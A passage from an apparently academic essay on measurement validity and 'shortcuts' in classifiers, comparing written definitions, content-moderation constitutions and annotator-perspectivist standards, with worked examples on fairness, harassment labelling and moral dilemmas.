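Some traditions in social science hold that establishing content validity requires a single agreed understanding of the construct. Jacobs and Wallach prefer to require only that researchers state which understanding they are operationalizing. They consider this more practical because people often want to measure contested constructs. Writing conception B into the handbook would meet their requirement.

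### Disputes about values

Fairness is their main example of a contested construct. COMPAS, a tool used in the American justice system, estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Angwin and colleagues showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. The developer, Northpointe, replied that Black and white defendants with a high-risk rating were equally likely to reoffend. Both claims can be true. When the groups reoffend at different rates, a tool like COMPAS cannot meet both standards of fairness.

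Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group will reoffend and 20 of 100 in another. A tool flags 80% of future reoffenders and 20% of everybody else in both groups, so its error rates are the same in both. In the first group it flags 40 reoffenders and 10 others, so 80% of the people it flags will reoffend. In the second it flags 16 reoffenders and 16 others, so only 50% will. Changing the tool so that flagged people were equally likely to reoffend in both groups would make its error rates unequal.

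According to Jacobs and Wallach, the two sides disagree about what fairness requires, although the dispute appears to be about formulas. They want people to argue about it as a question of values, because defendants and others affected by the choice cannot see it when it is presented as mathematics. For shortcuts, this means that a critic of the company's disrespect detector should say whether the model departs from the handbook or the handbook is wrong about disrespect.

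Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, extend the approach to generative AI and place these two complaints at different stages of measurement. They distinguish four levels. A *background concept* includes everything people mean by a term. A *systematized concept* is one explicit definition, including the observable signs that the concept is present. *Instruments* are the procedures for applying the definition, such as annotation guidelines and classifiers, and they produce the *measurements*. Conceptual debates are about whether the definition reflects what people want it to, while operational debates are about whether the instruments implement it. On this scheme, the quarrel between A and B is conceptual. A shortcut in a classifier is an operational failure, which a tester can look for once the definition is in place.

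Wallach and colleagues complain that machine learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Two widely used tests for stereotypes, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, gave crowdworkers only a high-level definition, so the workers had to rely on their own understandings, which could differ on whether a true generalisation about a group is a stereotype. A model that treats false generalisations differently from true ones might then appear either to have taken a shortcut or to have understood the concept better than some of the workers.

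### Three hundred lines on harassment

How detailed a definition has to be is partly an empirical question. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) of Cisco studied it for content moderation, where software sorts conversations into categories of harm. Their definitions, which they call "constitutions", each cover one category in ten parts, including required elements, exclusions, boundaries with neighbouring categories, worked examples and rulings on edge cases. The one for harassment is more than 300 lines long. Under it, a conversation is harassment only if it involves a real target, hostile personal intent and targeting behaviour, meaning behaviour that is sustained, coordinated or threatening.

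Each constitution defines two labels. *Intent* covers attempts to cause or obtain harm, and *content* covers harmful material that appears in the conversation. If a user asks for a defamatory message about a coworker and the model refuses, the conversation has harassing intent but no harassing content. A user who innocently asks for a summary of an abusive forum thread may get harassing content without any harassing intent.

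For one comparison, Berlin and Swanda used 392 conversations from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. Four people labelled every conversation with the full constitution in front of them. Berlin and Swanda compared the labels of the same three people throughout with those of three language models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1) that read the same document. The table gives the number of conversations per 1,000 on which each group of three did not all agree about intent.

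| Category | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

The large gap for non-violent crime is about 118 conversations for the people and 33 for the models. It may depend heavily on whether piracy counts as a crime. The constitution lists it as one, but three of the four annotators did not flag a request to download a copyrighted film for free, and Berlin and Swanda count about 100 similar cases. For harassment, the difference between people and models is small.

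They also examined the 91 cases in which most annotators disagreed with most models about intent, and found two common annotator errors. Some annotators filed a conversation under a neighbouring category instead of judging each category separately. Annotators also flagged content that looked harmful without applying the rules, for instance death threats with no identifiable target. Two of the four labelled a request for a convincing bomb threat as harassment, although the document requires a real target. They seem to have relied on violent language, which often accompanies harassment but does not amount to it, and in a model this would be called a shortcut. If the written definition is the standard, people can take shortcuts too, which is hard to say if the standard is human-likeness. But the annotators may instead have been applying a conception of harassment that includes bomb threats,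 and the labels alone don't show which.

A second comparison used WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT. For each category, Berlin and Swanda sampled 200 conversations that their software flagged as possibly harmful and 1,000 that it did not, then weighted the results to match how rare harm is in practice. Six models labelled each conversation twice, once with a one-paragraph definition and once with the constitution. The biggest improvement was for harassing intent, where disagreement between GPT-5.4 Mini and Opus 4.6 fell from 22.9 to 0.4 per 1,000, a factor of 57. Some of these results depend on a small number of positive cases, as few as 16 for harassment.

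A smaller model, GPT-5.4 Nano, did worse. In 93% of its disagreements with Opus 4.6, it flagged too much. It matched harmful keywords without applying the exclusions that followed, so it treated fictional characters as real targets and discussions of stereotypes as hate speech. This looks very much like a shortcut, because the document excludes fictional targets from harassment. Berlin and Swanda do not call it a shortcut, and they did not build matched pairs of conversations to isolate the effect of the keywords, though such pairs would be easy to write from the exclusions.

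The choice of definition also matters a great deal. When GPT-5.4 applied different definitions of non-violent crime to the HarmBench conversations, including four published by other organisations, its labels differed between definitions on 209 to 587 conversations per 1,000. A classifier could therefore follow one company's definition perfectly and contradict another's on more than half of these conversations.

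### Agreement between models

Three models can agree because they all follow the document or because they all use the same other rule instead. Suppose three models label the company's eight messages by whether they contain swearing. The models will agree on every message, but each will have a balanced accuracy of 50% whether the company uses A or B. Such agreement is evidence that the labels are reliable, but not that they are valid.

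Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) make this case against using language models as judges in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*. They cite evidence that these judges frequently apply their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in their instructions. In one experiment they cite, adding an apology to an unsafe prompt could lead a model to classify it as harmless. This is close to a shortcut, because an apology does not make a request safe under any ordinary definition. They also warn that models agree with each other more than people do on contested tasks such as detecting hate speech, so replacing people with models can hide disagreement that matters.

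Berlin and Swanda have a partial answer. They use disagreement between models to find places where the document is unclear, and don't treat agreement as proof that a label is correct. They also chose models from three companies to reduce the chance of shared biases. When models disagree, software traces the disagreement to a section of the constitution and proposes a change, which a person reviews. But a shortcut shared by all the models produces no disagreement, so it never triggers a review.

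A defender of written definitions can accept this and still hold that a label is correct if it follows from the document, however many models agree. In practice, though, somebody has to work out what follows. If a panel of models does this and its labels become the answer key, a new model that takes the same shortcut as the panel will score perfectly. To prevent this, people would have to check some of the unanimous labels against the text, especially in cases that fall under an exclusion. This takes more work than counting disagreements, but people can do it without agreeing on what harassment ultimately is.

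### Definitions as proxies

Even a model that follows its definition exactly may measure the wrong thing. Jacobs and Wallach discuss models that American health systems use to select patients for programmes of extra care. The developers reasoned that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, and many of them used the future cost of a patient's care as their measure of need. But a patient's costs also depend on access to care, and Black patients had lower costs than white patients with comparable needs. Obermeyer and colleagues found that only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black.

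Under the explicit definition "need means future cost", a model that predicted costs perfectly would take no shortcut. The people who wrote the definition took a shortcut by equating need with cost, which goes along with need in familiar cases. Obermeyer and colleagues could show this because there are other ways to measure how sick people are, and Black and white patients with the same predicted costs turned out not to be equally healthy. We have no comparable way to check a handbook's definition of respect.

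A more careful definition might avoid this, but a more precise definition can also leave out part of the concept. Wallach and colleagues take the example of text that demeans social groups, and consider a definition that covers text threatening people's "sense of security or dignity". That is close to what people care about, but two annotators can accept it and still disagree about dignity. The next step is to list patterns in language, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease, which annotators can count much more consistently. But members of the groups may object to what the list leaves out. Wallach and colleagues report one such objection from their own work, that the list didn't include calling disabled people "inspirational". Whoever writes the list settles in advance a dispute about the concept that the vaguer definition leaves to the annotators, and may settle it wrongly.

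Berlin and Swanda's revisions show the same difficulty. Their first constitution for harassment excluded political criticism of public figures. On HarmBench it missed 26 conversations that counted as harassment, 17 of which were requests to fabricate defamatory content about named politicians. All four annotators had labelled 23 of the 26 as harassment. A later version raised the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, from 0.47 to 0.65. A request for an article arguing that the death toll of the Armenian genocide was grossly inflated also led them to conclude that their definition of hate speech had a gap.

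If the document were the only standard, it could not have a gap, because whatever it left out would not be harassment or hate speech. Berlin and Swanda evidently have in mind something further that the document is supposed to express. The defender can reply that the document is the standard for the model, while the purposes of the people who wrote it are the standard for the document. This is coherent, and it matches the distinction between operational and conceptual debates. It also puts the writers in the position of Dworkin's father, who could learn from his children that his examples of fairness were incomplete.

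The reply limits what a shortcut diagnosis can show. Suppose a model flags harassment of politicians because it responds to insults, and the first constitution excludes such cases. By that document's standard, it may be correct to say that the model relies on insults instead of the required elements. But this doesn't show that the model lacks the concept of harassment, since the document's authors later changed their minds about some of these cases. A model can also learn the list of demeaning patterns without having the concept of demeaning somebody.

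### Features and violations

A definition can be clear about which features matter and still give different answers depending on how people apply it. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested this with invented rules on four subjects: clothing at an office or school, school meals, dogs in an apartment building and comments in an online forum. Each rule named three features, any one of which was a violation. For example, a dog broke the pet code if it was large, was poorly groomed or looked aggressive.

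Each setting had 2,000 pictures or comments, and in each condition 20 people labelled every item. In the *descriptive* condition, participants said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers then applied the rule themselves, recording a violation if a participant had ticked any feature. In the *normative* condition, participants saw the rule, said whether the item violated it, and then said which features justified their answer. Since the rule depended only on the features, the two procedures should have given the same results.

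On average, the share of people whose answers amounted to a violation differed between the conditions by about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments and 20 for meals and dogs. When people judged the rule directly, they found violations less often and were less likely to report 11 of the 12 features as present. The difference in violations was statistically significant for 3.5% of individual comments and 37.8% of individual meals. Among meals on which at least 20% of the descriptive labels disagreed, it was significant for 63%.

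The researchers also tested whether the normative group judged differently because it had more context, since a skirt may look short for an office and ordinary for a party. In a third condition, participants judged the features after learning the purpose, such as deciding whether the clothes suited an office or school. The difference from the normative condition remained, including when the researchers asked about compliance instead of violation. They suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer could harm somebody, whereas a wrong answer about a dog's size is only an inaccurate description.

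Balagopalan and colleagues also trained image and text classifiers on descriptive or normative labels and tested them all on normative labels. Those trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and reported too many violations. Training on descriptive labels reduced accuracy as much as corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95% of the data. The participants were all online workers in the United States and Canada, and the researchers chose items in which a feature was arguably present, so the sizes of the effects may not hold elsewhere.

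One short rule produced two answer keys, which is a problem for the definition view. Its defenders could say that the descriptive key is correct because it follows the rule mechanically, and that the normative participants were too lenient. But Balagopalan and colleagues doubt that those participants made errors, and courts and other institutions often reach a verdict before stating the facts that justify it. A better response is to write the treatment of doubtful cases into the document, for instance by replacing "large" with a weight limit. Berlin and Swanda's harassment constitution includes an instruction for doubtful cases, under which raters flag a conversation only when every required element is unambiguously present. The three leading models still disagreed 191 times on WildChat, and a check of a sample suggested that most of these cases were genuinely ambiguous. The models applied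 the same instruction about caution differently, and a person could decide the cases only by adding their own view of how suspicious to be of the user.

The disagreement between the two groups in the experiment affects the answer key more than it affects the diagnosis of shortcuts. Both groups worked with the same three features and differed mainly in how much evidence they required before reporting one. A model that judged dogs by whether the photograph showed a garden would be taking a shortcut under either group's key. A model that merely called too many medium-sized dogs large would be using a relevant feature with the wrong cutoff, which is a different fault if a shortcut is defined as reliance on irrelevant features.

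### Criteria that change during grading

The definition view assumes that people can write the definition before they use it to grade a model. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed nine software developers trying to do this. The developers used a tool that helped them write criteria for a language model's outputs and turn those criteria into automatic checks. In the supplied task, the model extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets, and the developers graded its outputs as good or bad.

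Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw unexpected kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants began by requiring every extracted entity to be a proper noun. After seeing that the outputs contained varying numbers of proper nouns, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. One of the two also twice mentioned giving a bad grade to stay consistent with earlier grades, without believing the output was bad. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*: people need criteria to grade outputs, but they discover their criteria by grading. They doubt that more time would end it, and compare it to a court where new cases keep arriving.

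Nine developers in short sessions are a small sample, and whether something is a proper noun is hardly contested. Later work supports the main observation. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) asked experts and lay users in nutrition and mathematics teaching to write criteria before and after seeing a model's answers, and had five language models do the same. The criteria changed between the two stages. They also became more alike, because both people and models wrote criteria about features present in the answers. The researchers warn that criteria models write in this way may overfit to flawed answers.

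A study of scientists suggests that judgments can vary while the criteria behind them stay fairly steady. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, among other ideas written by AI. The two ratings agreed only moderately, scoring 0.59 on a correlation measure where 1 means perfect agreement. But the researchers weighted originality, feasibility, clarity and other qualities much the same way in both rounds. When Zhang and colleagues tuned an AI system to the first round of ratings, its later ideas seemed better, but the gain disappeared once they corrected for changes in how people rated the repeated idea. The average rating of that idea rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could be chance, so some of what they call drift may be ordinary inconsistency. The steadier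 weights matter more for the question of shortcuts, because a conception consists largely of which features count and how much.

The obvious reply to criteria drift is to number each version of the definition. A company can report that a model takes a shortcut relative to version 1.5 of its harassment definition, and the report stays true after version 1.6 appears. The company can rerun the test against version 1.6 to find out whether the fault still matters.

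Version numbers do not help, however, if the model's own behaviour shaped the revision. The two developers relaxed their rule about proper nouns after seeing outputs that broke it, and some of those outputs would have passed under the new rule. The company could do the same with its handbook. If every model it tries flags messages that contain swearing, its managers may come to see swearing as disrespectful and add it to the definition, which would turn the shortcut into the intended solution. They may have learned something about disrespect from the outputs, or they may just have got used to them. One safeguard is to revise the definition on one set of cases, freeze it, and then test on another. Berlin and Swanda refined their constitutions on customer conversations and other public datasets, and kept HarmBench and WildChat for the evaluation.

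## The view that annotators' judgments are the standard

Whoever writes a definition of harassment or respect takes a side in the dispute about it. Some researchers would rather keep the annotators' own judgments and give up the idea of one right answer per message. If six of ten annotators find the trainee's note to the director acceptable and four find it disrespectful, these researchers treat the split as information, and a dataset that records only "acceptable" loses part of that information.

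Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) call this approach *data perspectivism* in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*. In its weak version, researchers collect labels from many people but combine them into one label per item, usually by some kind of majority vote. In its strong version, they keep all the labels for training and testing. The standard for a model is then either each annotator's judgment or the spread of judgments across annotators.

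Perspectivists write mostly about labels and seldom about shortcuts in models, so using their view to diagnose shortcuts means extending it. It also requires knowing what the annotators were asked to do.

### Asking for an opinion or for a ruling

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two ways of collecting labels. *Prescriptive* annotation asks people to apply one belief, which the guidelines spell out. If they disagree, either somebody misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate. *Descriptive* annotation asks people for their own judgment, and the labels then work like answers to a survey. (Balagopalan and colleagues use "descriptive" differently, for labels that record whether a feature is present.)

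Röttger and colleagues consider neither method better in general. A social media company with a content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher who wants to know what people find hateful needs descriptive ones. They object to datasets whose creators never chose between the two, because the labels neither reflect one belief consistently nor record a range of beliefs.

They illustrated the difference with 60 annotators in three groups of 20, who all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful, and their agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.20. The second group received detailed guidelines and reached 0.78. The third received only a short definition of hate speech and reached 0.15. The third group also disagreed about much the same posts as the first, which suggests that annotators given only a short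 definition rely on their own views.

The 0.78 shows that people can largely set their own views aside when they have detailed guidelines. A perspectivist would say the guidelines hid a disagreement that was visible in the other two groups.

### What a shortcut would be

If each annotator's judgment is the standard, a shortcut is a feature that predicts an annotator's labels but that the annotator would not accept as a reason for them. For example, a tired annotator might flag every message that contains a swear word, including one about a broken printer. A model trained on these labels learns to flag messages with swear words, and it predicts the labels very well. If the annotator then sees the printer message again, next to the reason "it contains a swear word", and withdraws the label, the model has taken a shortcut by the annotator's own standard.

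Another annotator flags the trainee's note because they believe juniors should not correct directors in public, and still says so a month later. A model that uses rank to predict this person's labels has not taken a shortcut, even if a supporter of conception A thinks the person is wrong. The labels don't distinguish the two annotators, so a tester has to ask them.

If the spread of judgments is the standard, a shortcut is a rule that predicts the majority judgment but not the spread. For example, ten annotators might judge the same eight workplace messages, six using conception A (contempt only) and four using conception B (contempt or a breach of rank). A model that flags only contempt would match the majority but miss the spread, so it would be using a shortcut.

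| Messages | Number | Annotators who flag them | Majority label | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With contempt | 4 | 10 of 10 | Disrespectful | Disrespectful |
| Breach of rank only | 2 | 4 of 10 | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Neither | 2 | 0 of 10 | Acceptable | Acceptable |

The model matches the majority on all eight messages, so its accuracy is 100%. It also matches 72 of the 80 individual labels. All eight misses come from the four supporters of B, who each disagree with the model on two of the eight messages. For each message, the model predicts that either 100% or 0% of annotators will flag it. This prediction is off by 40 percentage points on the two disputed messages and by zero on the rest, or 10 points on average. This fault will be less visible in tests with fewer disputed messages.

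If two supporters of B replace two supporters of A, the majority now flags the two disputed messages, and the model's accuracy drops from 100% to 75%. This works like an out-of-distribution test in which the annotators change and the messages stay the same. A model that had learned which messages each camp flags would need only the camps' new proportions to predict the majority's labels.

The contempt rule counts as a shortcut only in the broader sense in which Geirhos and colleagues said that a network equates texture with the whole object. All ten annotators consider contempt relevant, and the model's error is to leave out rank. A model can also match the spread of the annotators' judgments by using a shortcut in the strict sense. If every message to the director happens to breach rank, the model could predict a 40% share whenever a message without contempt contains the director's name,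 a feature that none of the annotators uses.

Researchers often skip the comparison that would expose the contempt rule. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) cite a finding that most perspectivist papers still evaluate models against averaged labels. They say this is because a model usually has to give one answer, and researchers can measure that answer's quality only by how close it is to the average.

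### Error, ambiguity and values

A four-to-six split among annotators may not be worth preserving, because some may have clicked the wrong button or the message may have been too short to interpret. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) separates cases that have several valid answers from factual matters on which people misread the guidelines or lose attention. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) matches causes of disagreement with remedies. Researchers can replace poor or incomplete material, and they can give more weight to the more accurate annotators when competence varies and the task has a checkable answer. Neither remedy helps when two competent people read the same clear message and disagree because they care about different things.

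Basile and colleagues add that agreement can also be low on questions that aren't matters of opinion. They cite a kappa of 0.25 for grading ovarian cancer slides, about as low as the kappa for personal feelings about hate in Röttger and colleagues' experiment. One therefore can't tell from a low kappa which kind of disagreement caused it.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, try to tell the kinds apart statistically. They begin as Jacobs and Wallach did with height, with a true value and an error:

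*Y*ᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + εᵢⱼₜ

Here *Y*ᵢⱼₜ is the label that annotator *i* gives item *j* on occasion *t*, and μⱼ is the item's true label. They split the error into three parts:

εᵢⱼₜ = βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

The first part, βⱼ, is how difficult the item is for everybody. The term ρᵢ is the annotator's stable tendency, such as making the same mistakes every time for lack of medical knowledge, and σᵢⱼₜ is momentary noise, such as tiredness. Since labels like "offensive" are categories and not numbers, in practice the sum determines how likely a correct label is.

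This version assumes one truth per item. To allow for several, Chew and colleagues give each annotator a truth of their own,

μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ,

where δᵢⱼ is the annotator's stable departure from the shared interpretation. Two people may consistently label "You're being ridiculous" differently because they draw the line for offensiveness in different places, and neither is making a mistake. But somebody who considers sarcasm offensive and fails to notice it in "Whatever you say, boss" is making a mistake by their own standard. The difference between these cases is what a tester needs in order to say that a feature predicts an annotator's labels without the annotator standing by it.

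Labels alone rarely show whether a person who flags few messages has a high threshold or is missing things, since both would be stable over time.

### Asking annotators again

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, separated error from variation by asking annotators to reassess their reasons. Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and said whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose more than one label but had to give a one-sentence reason for each, which produced 1,933 label-reason pairs. At least a month later, the same annotators judged whether each reason made sense for its label, without seeing who had written it. *VariErr NLI* counts a label as an error if nobody who gave it still accepted their own reason for it.

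In one item, the first sentence says that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the second says that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose "neither" because the text gives no maximum price. Another chose "contradiction" because the text says 5 or 6 cents. In the second round, that annotator rejected their own reason, although two colleagues accepted it. The label therefore counts as an error, though a vote among colleagues would have kept it.

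Before the second round, agreement was 0.35 on a measure where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.50 once the researchers removed the pairs that were rejected by the same annotators who wrote them, and to 0.69 when they kept only the pairs that most of the other annotators accepted. The annotators identified errors of their own in 188 of the 500 items. After they withdrew those labels, an item still had 1.5 different labels on average, down from about 1.8. Much of the disagreement was therefore not due to carelessness, at least on these items, which came from a collection on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

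The procedure suits the cases of the tired annotator and the printer very well. However, VariErr concerns inference between sentences and contains no judgments about values. An annotator who overlooked the words "as low as" can notice the mistake on a second reading, but thinking that juniors owe directors deference need not involve overlooking anything. Annotators might therefore withdraw far fewer labels about respect. They might also withdraw some for bad reasons, since they see what their colleagues wrote and may go along with it.

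### Testing for individual truths

Chew and colleagues used VariErr's second round to test whether a task has one truth per item or one per annotator. They modelled the probability that judge *k* accepts the reason that labeller *i* gave for item *j*:

logit *P*(accept) = α + *u*(item *j*) + *u*(labeller *i*) + *u*(judge *k*) + *u*(pair *i*, *k*)

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, α is a baseline, and each *u* is an adjustment for an item, person or pair of people. If the adjustments for items vary most, everybody finds the same cases hard, and a single truth is a reasonable assumption. If the adjustments for labellers and pairs vary most, some people keep accepting each other's reasons and rejecting other people's, and individual truths fit better.

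| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Judge | 1.16 |
| Item | 0.94 |
| Labeller–judge pair | 0.23 |
| Labeller | 0.02 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that the task is closer to individual truths, but these numbers are mixed. In their profile for individual truths, the variance for labellers and pairs is much larger than the variance for items, whereas here the variance for items is about four times that for pairs. The largest figure reflects how strictly each of only four judges assessed other people's reasons, and judges who differ in strictness can still agree about the right answer.

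Their other comparison supports individual truths better. They first counted a label as an error if it departed from the consensus, and found that the odds of an error were about nine times as high for ambiguous items. Some of this was to be expected, because they identified ambiguous items from the annotations themselves. They then counted a label as an error if its author later rejected it. By this definition, ambiguity reduced the odds of an error by about a third, and annotators differed from each other far more than items did. People apparently found their own decisions on ambiguous items coherent even when others disagreed. However, large differences between annotators would also appear if some admitted mistakes more readily than others.

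Chew and colleagues note that two annotators may keep accepting each other's reasons because they share a heuristic, such as giving too much weight to words that appear in both sentences. In the office example, two people who both react to swear words would get the same result on this test as two people who share a conception of respect. The test can therefore find a pattern in the disagreement without showing whether it comes from a shared conception or a shared shortcut.

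### Divided opinions on moral dilemmas

The best evidence on majorities and spreads in value judgments comes from Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*. They collected dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. They kept every commenter's verdict and reason, not just the most popular verdict. They then had a language model rewrite the posts and discarded those the model still recognised as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 verdicts.

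The researchers put each dilemma to a model as many times as there were human verdicts, then calculated

Δ = | share of people who answered "acceptable" − share of the model's answers that were "acceptable" |.

Several GPT models averaged a Δ of about 0.25, and a panel of different models did best, with 0.22. The models' judgments were close to people's when more than 90% of commenters agreed. On the most divided dilemmas, Δ rose to about 0.30 for the panel and 0.34 for the GPT models, which often kept giving the same answer, usually "acceptable".

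For comparison, a rule that always gives the majority's verdict would have a Δ equal to the size of the minority, so it would do very well at high consensus and badly at low consensus. The dilemmas are spread evenly between full agreement and an even split, so this rule would also average about 0.25. By this measure, the GPT models represented the range of opinion about as well as a rule that ignores minorities. They did somewhat better than the rule on the most divided dilemmas, where its Δ would be about 0.45.

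The models' reasons were also less varied than people's. Russo and colleagues sorted the values that people and models mentioned into 60 types. The ten most common types made up 81.6% of the models' mentions but only 35.2% of people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, 2026), a later study of 500 moral judgments, found that models often chose the same label as most annotators while appealing to different moral grounds. Agreement with the majority's label can therefore hide differences in reasons as well as the absence of minority views.

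Russo and colleagues reduced the gap by giving the models sets of values sampled from those people mention on similar topics. The average Δ fell from 0.22 to 0.08, and on the most divided dilemmas from 0.31 to 0.05. They drew these values from the same collection of human reasons, so the improvement might be smaller with a different group of people. But the result suggests the models could express a wider range of views than they did by default.

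The models in this study, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. A more recent study, *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), reports that models were less certain about questions on which three human annotators agreed less. This shows some sensitivity to disagreement, but for most models the most frequent mismatch was that an annotator took a side and the model chose "uncertain". If two annotators say yes and one says no, a model's answer of "uncertain" reflects the difficulty of the question but doesn't match any annotator's view.

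Failing to match the spread of annotators' judgments is a serious fault in a model meant to represent a population, but it is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. A person who consistently applies conception A to the trainee's note would have a Δ of 0.4 against the ten annotators, a worse result than the GPT models had on divided dilemmas.

### Shortcuts that annotators take

Annotators' judgments are an odd standard for what counts as a shortcut if annotators take shortcuts themselves. In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) studied whether they do, using 73 online workers who wrote 1,225 difficult multiple-choice questions about Wikipedia passages. The researchers recorded signs of low effort, such as little time spent, few keystrokes and copying from the passage. These signs correlated moderately with the workers' results on the cognitive reflection test,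 in which the answer that first comes to mind is usually wrong.

Questions written by workers who showed the strongest signs of taking shortcuts were easier for models that rely on crude rules. Models trained on those workers' questions also generalised worse. Models can thus learn shortcuts from the people who write their training data, although the effect may be larger or smaller when people judge whether something is hateful, which is a different task from writing questions.

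Working conditions also distort annotators' judgments. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, describes workers in insecure jobs who put the client's wishes before their honest judgment because disagreeing can cost them money. It also reports that people who check a label suggested by a model tend to confirm it. Testing a new model against these "human" labels partly means testing it against the older model that suggested them.

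A perspectivist has a fairly good reply to Malaviya and colleagues. If the standard is what annotators would stand by, a hasty label is not part of it, and a second round like VariErr's can remove that label. The reply is weaker for workers who fear for their pay, since they have the same reason to please the client in the second round. The reply fails for heuristics that annotators are happy to defend. If the two annotators who labelled Berlin and Swanda's bomb-threat request as harassment stood by "it contains violent language" as their reason, a perspectivist would have to accept this as their view of harassment.

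### When annotators are prejudiced

Röttger and colleagues cite research in which annotators who were not Black were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. If such annotators' labels are the standard, dialect is relevant to toxicity, and a model that penalises the dialect is not using a shortcut. Yet cases like this are why people look for shortcuts in toxicity detectors.

Fleisig and colleagues point out that averaging does not solve this. An annotator whose labels are far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but not necessarily prejudiced. An annotator from the community that a post is about may label it differently because they understand it better, and the average may then reflect the other annotators' prejudice. Keeping the individual labels at least preserves the disagreement.

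Human judgments can also expose a prejudiced system. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues audited four filters that remove text before training and three guardrails that block harmful text when a model is in use. The guardrails' decisions correlated with those of a simple blocklist of sexual vocabulary. The blocklist and all three guardrails flagged sentences that mention transgender people 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as sentences that mention cisgender people. Annotators would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged.

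Judged against people's judgments, the systems appear to rely on vocabulary rather than harm. But those people were two linguistics students whose agreement had a kappa of 0.46, and the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often the systems are wrong on ordinary text.

Perspectivists can respond to prejudice by choosing their annotators. Röttger and colleagues mention a project that asked women journalists to label harassment directed at women journalists. Perspectivists can also ask annotators for their reasons. An annotator who flagged a post in African American English might withdraw the label after seeing the same content in another dialect. Research that Röttger and colleagues cite suggests that targeted prompts reduce racial bias in labels but do not eliminate it.

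Some annotators will presumably defend prejudiced labels, and an entire community may share the prejudice. To exclude such labels, a perspectivist has to say that the annotators are wrong about toxicity or that their judgments shouldn't count. Either claim relies on a standard other than the annotators' judgments.

### Few labels per person

The spread of opinion is also hard to measure. Suppose 40% of a company's staff would call the trainee's note disrespectful, and the company asks four of them at random. The observed share can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, so it is never exactly 40%. There is a 13% chance that nobody flags the note and an 18% chance that at least three of the four do. The typical error (the standard deviation) is about 24 percentage points, and it takes 100 annotators to reduce it to 5. A model that correctly predicted 40% could therefore score badly against the four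 labels.

*DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes a real dataset in which four annotators rated items on an 11-point scale, and warns that such labels may be only a noisy sample of what people think. Röttger and colleagues estimate that getting a representative spread of judgments takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item. One study they cite recruited 641 people but had them label only 15 examples.

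Using each person's own judgments as the standard instead requires many labels from each person. Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues (2026), in *Who Decides What Is Harmful?*, built a filter that learns what each user finds hateful. It treats a user's profile as fully reliable only after 100 ratings. Until then it also uses what is typical of the population, so a new user's filter mostly reflects other people's judgments.

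The filter also shows how a personal profile can go wrong. It scores content on dimensions such as insult and violence, and weights each dimension by how much the scores vary across everything the user has seen. Two users who saw the same posts and rated them in opposite ways would therefore get the same weights, though different thresholds, because the weights depend on what users saw rather than what they care about. Gajewska and colleagues still report accuracy up to 32% higher than filters without personal profiles, so the profiles do capture something about the users.

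More labels may not be the main remedy. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested 15 algorithms that predict individual annotators' ratings on 46 datasets. The number of labels an annotator had supplied made no significant difference to how well the algorithms predicted that person's ratings, but the more an annotator disagreed with the others, the worse the predictions were. This second result held whichever family of algorithms the researchers left out of the analysis.

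The result is awkward for perspectivism, which was meant to represent people like these. It may mean that the algorithms still favour the majority's judgments, as the contempt rule does. But it is a correlation, and some annotators who disagree with everybody are careless, so no algorithm could predict their judgments well. Asking annotators to reassess their reasons would help separate the careless from the dissenting, but it would take a long time, since each of VariErr's annotators spent about 41 hours on 500 items.

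## The view that an agreed core is enough

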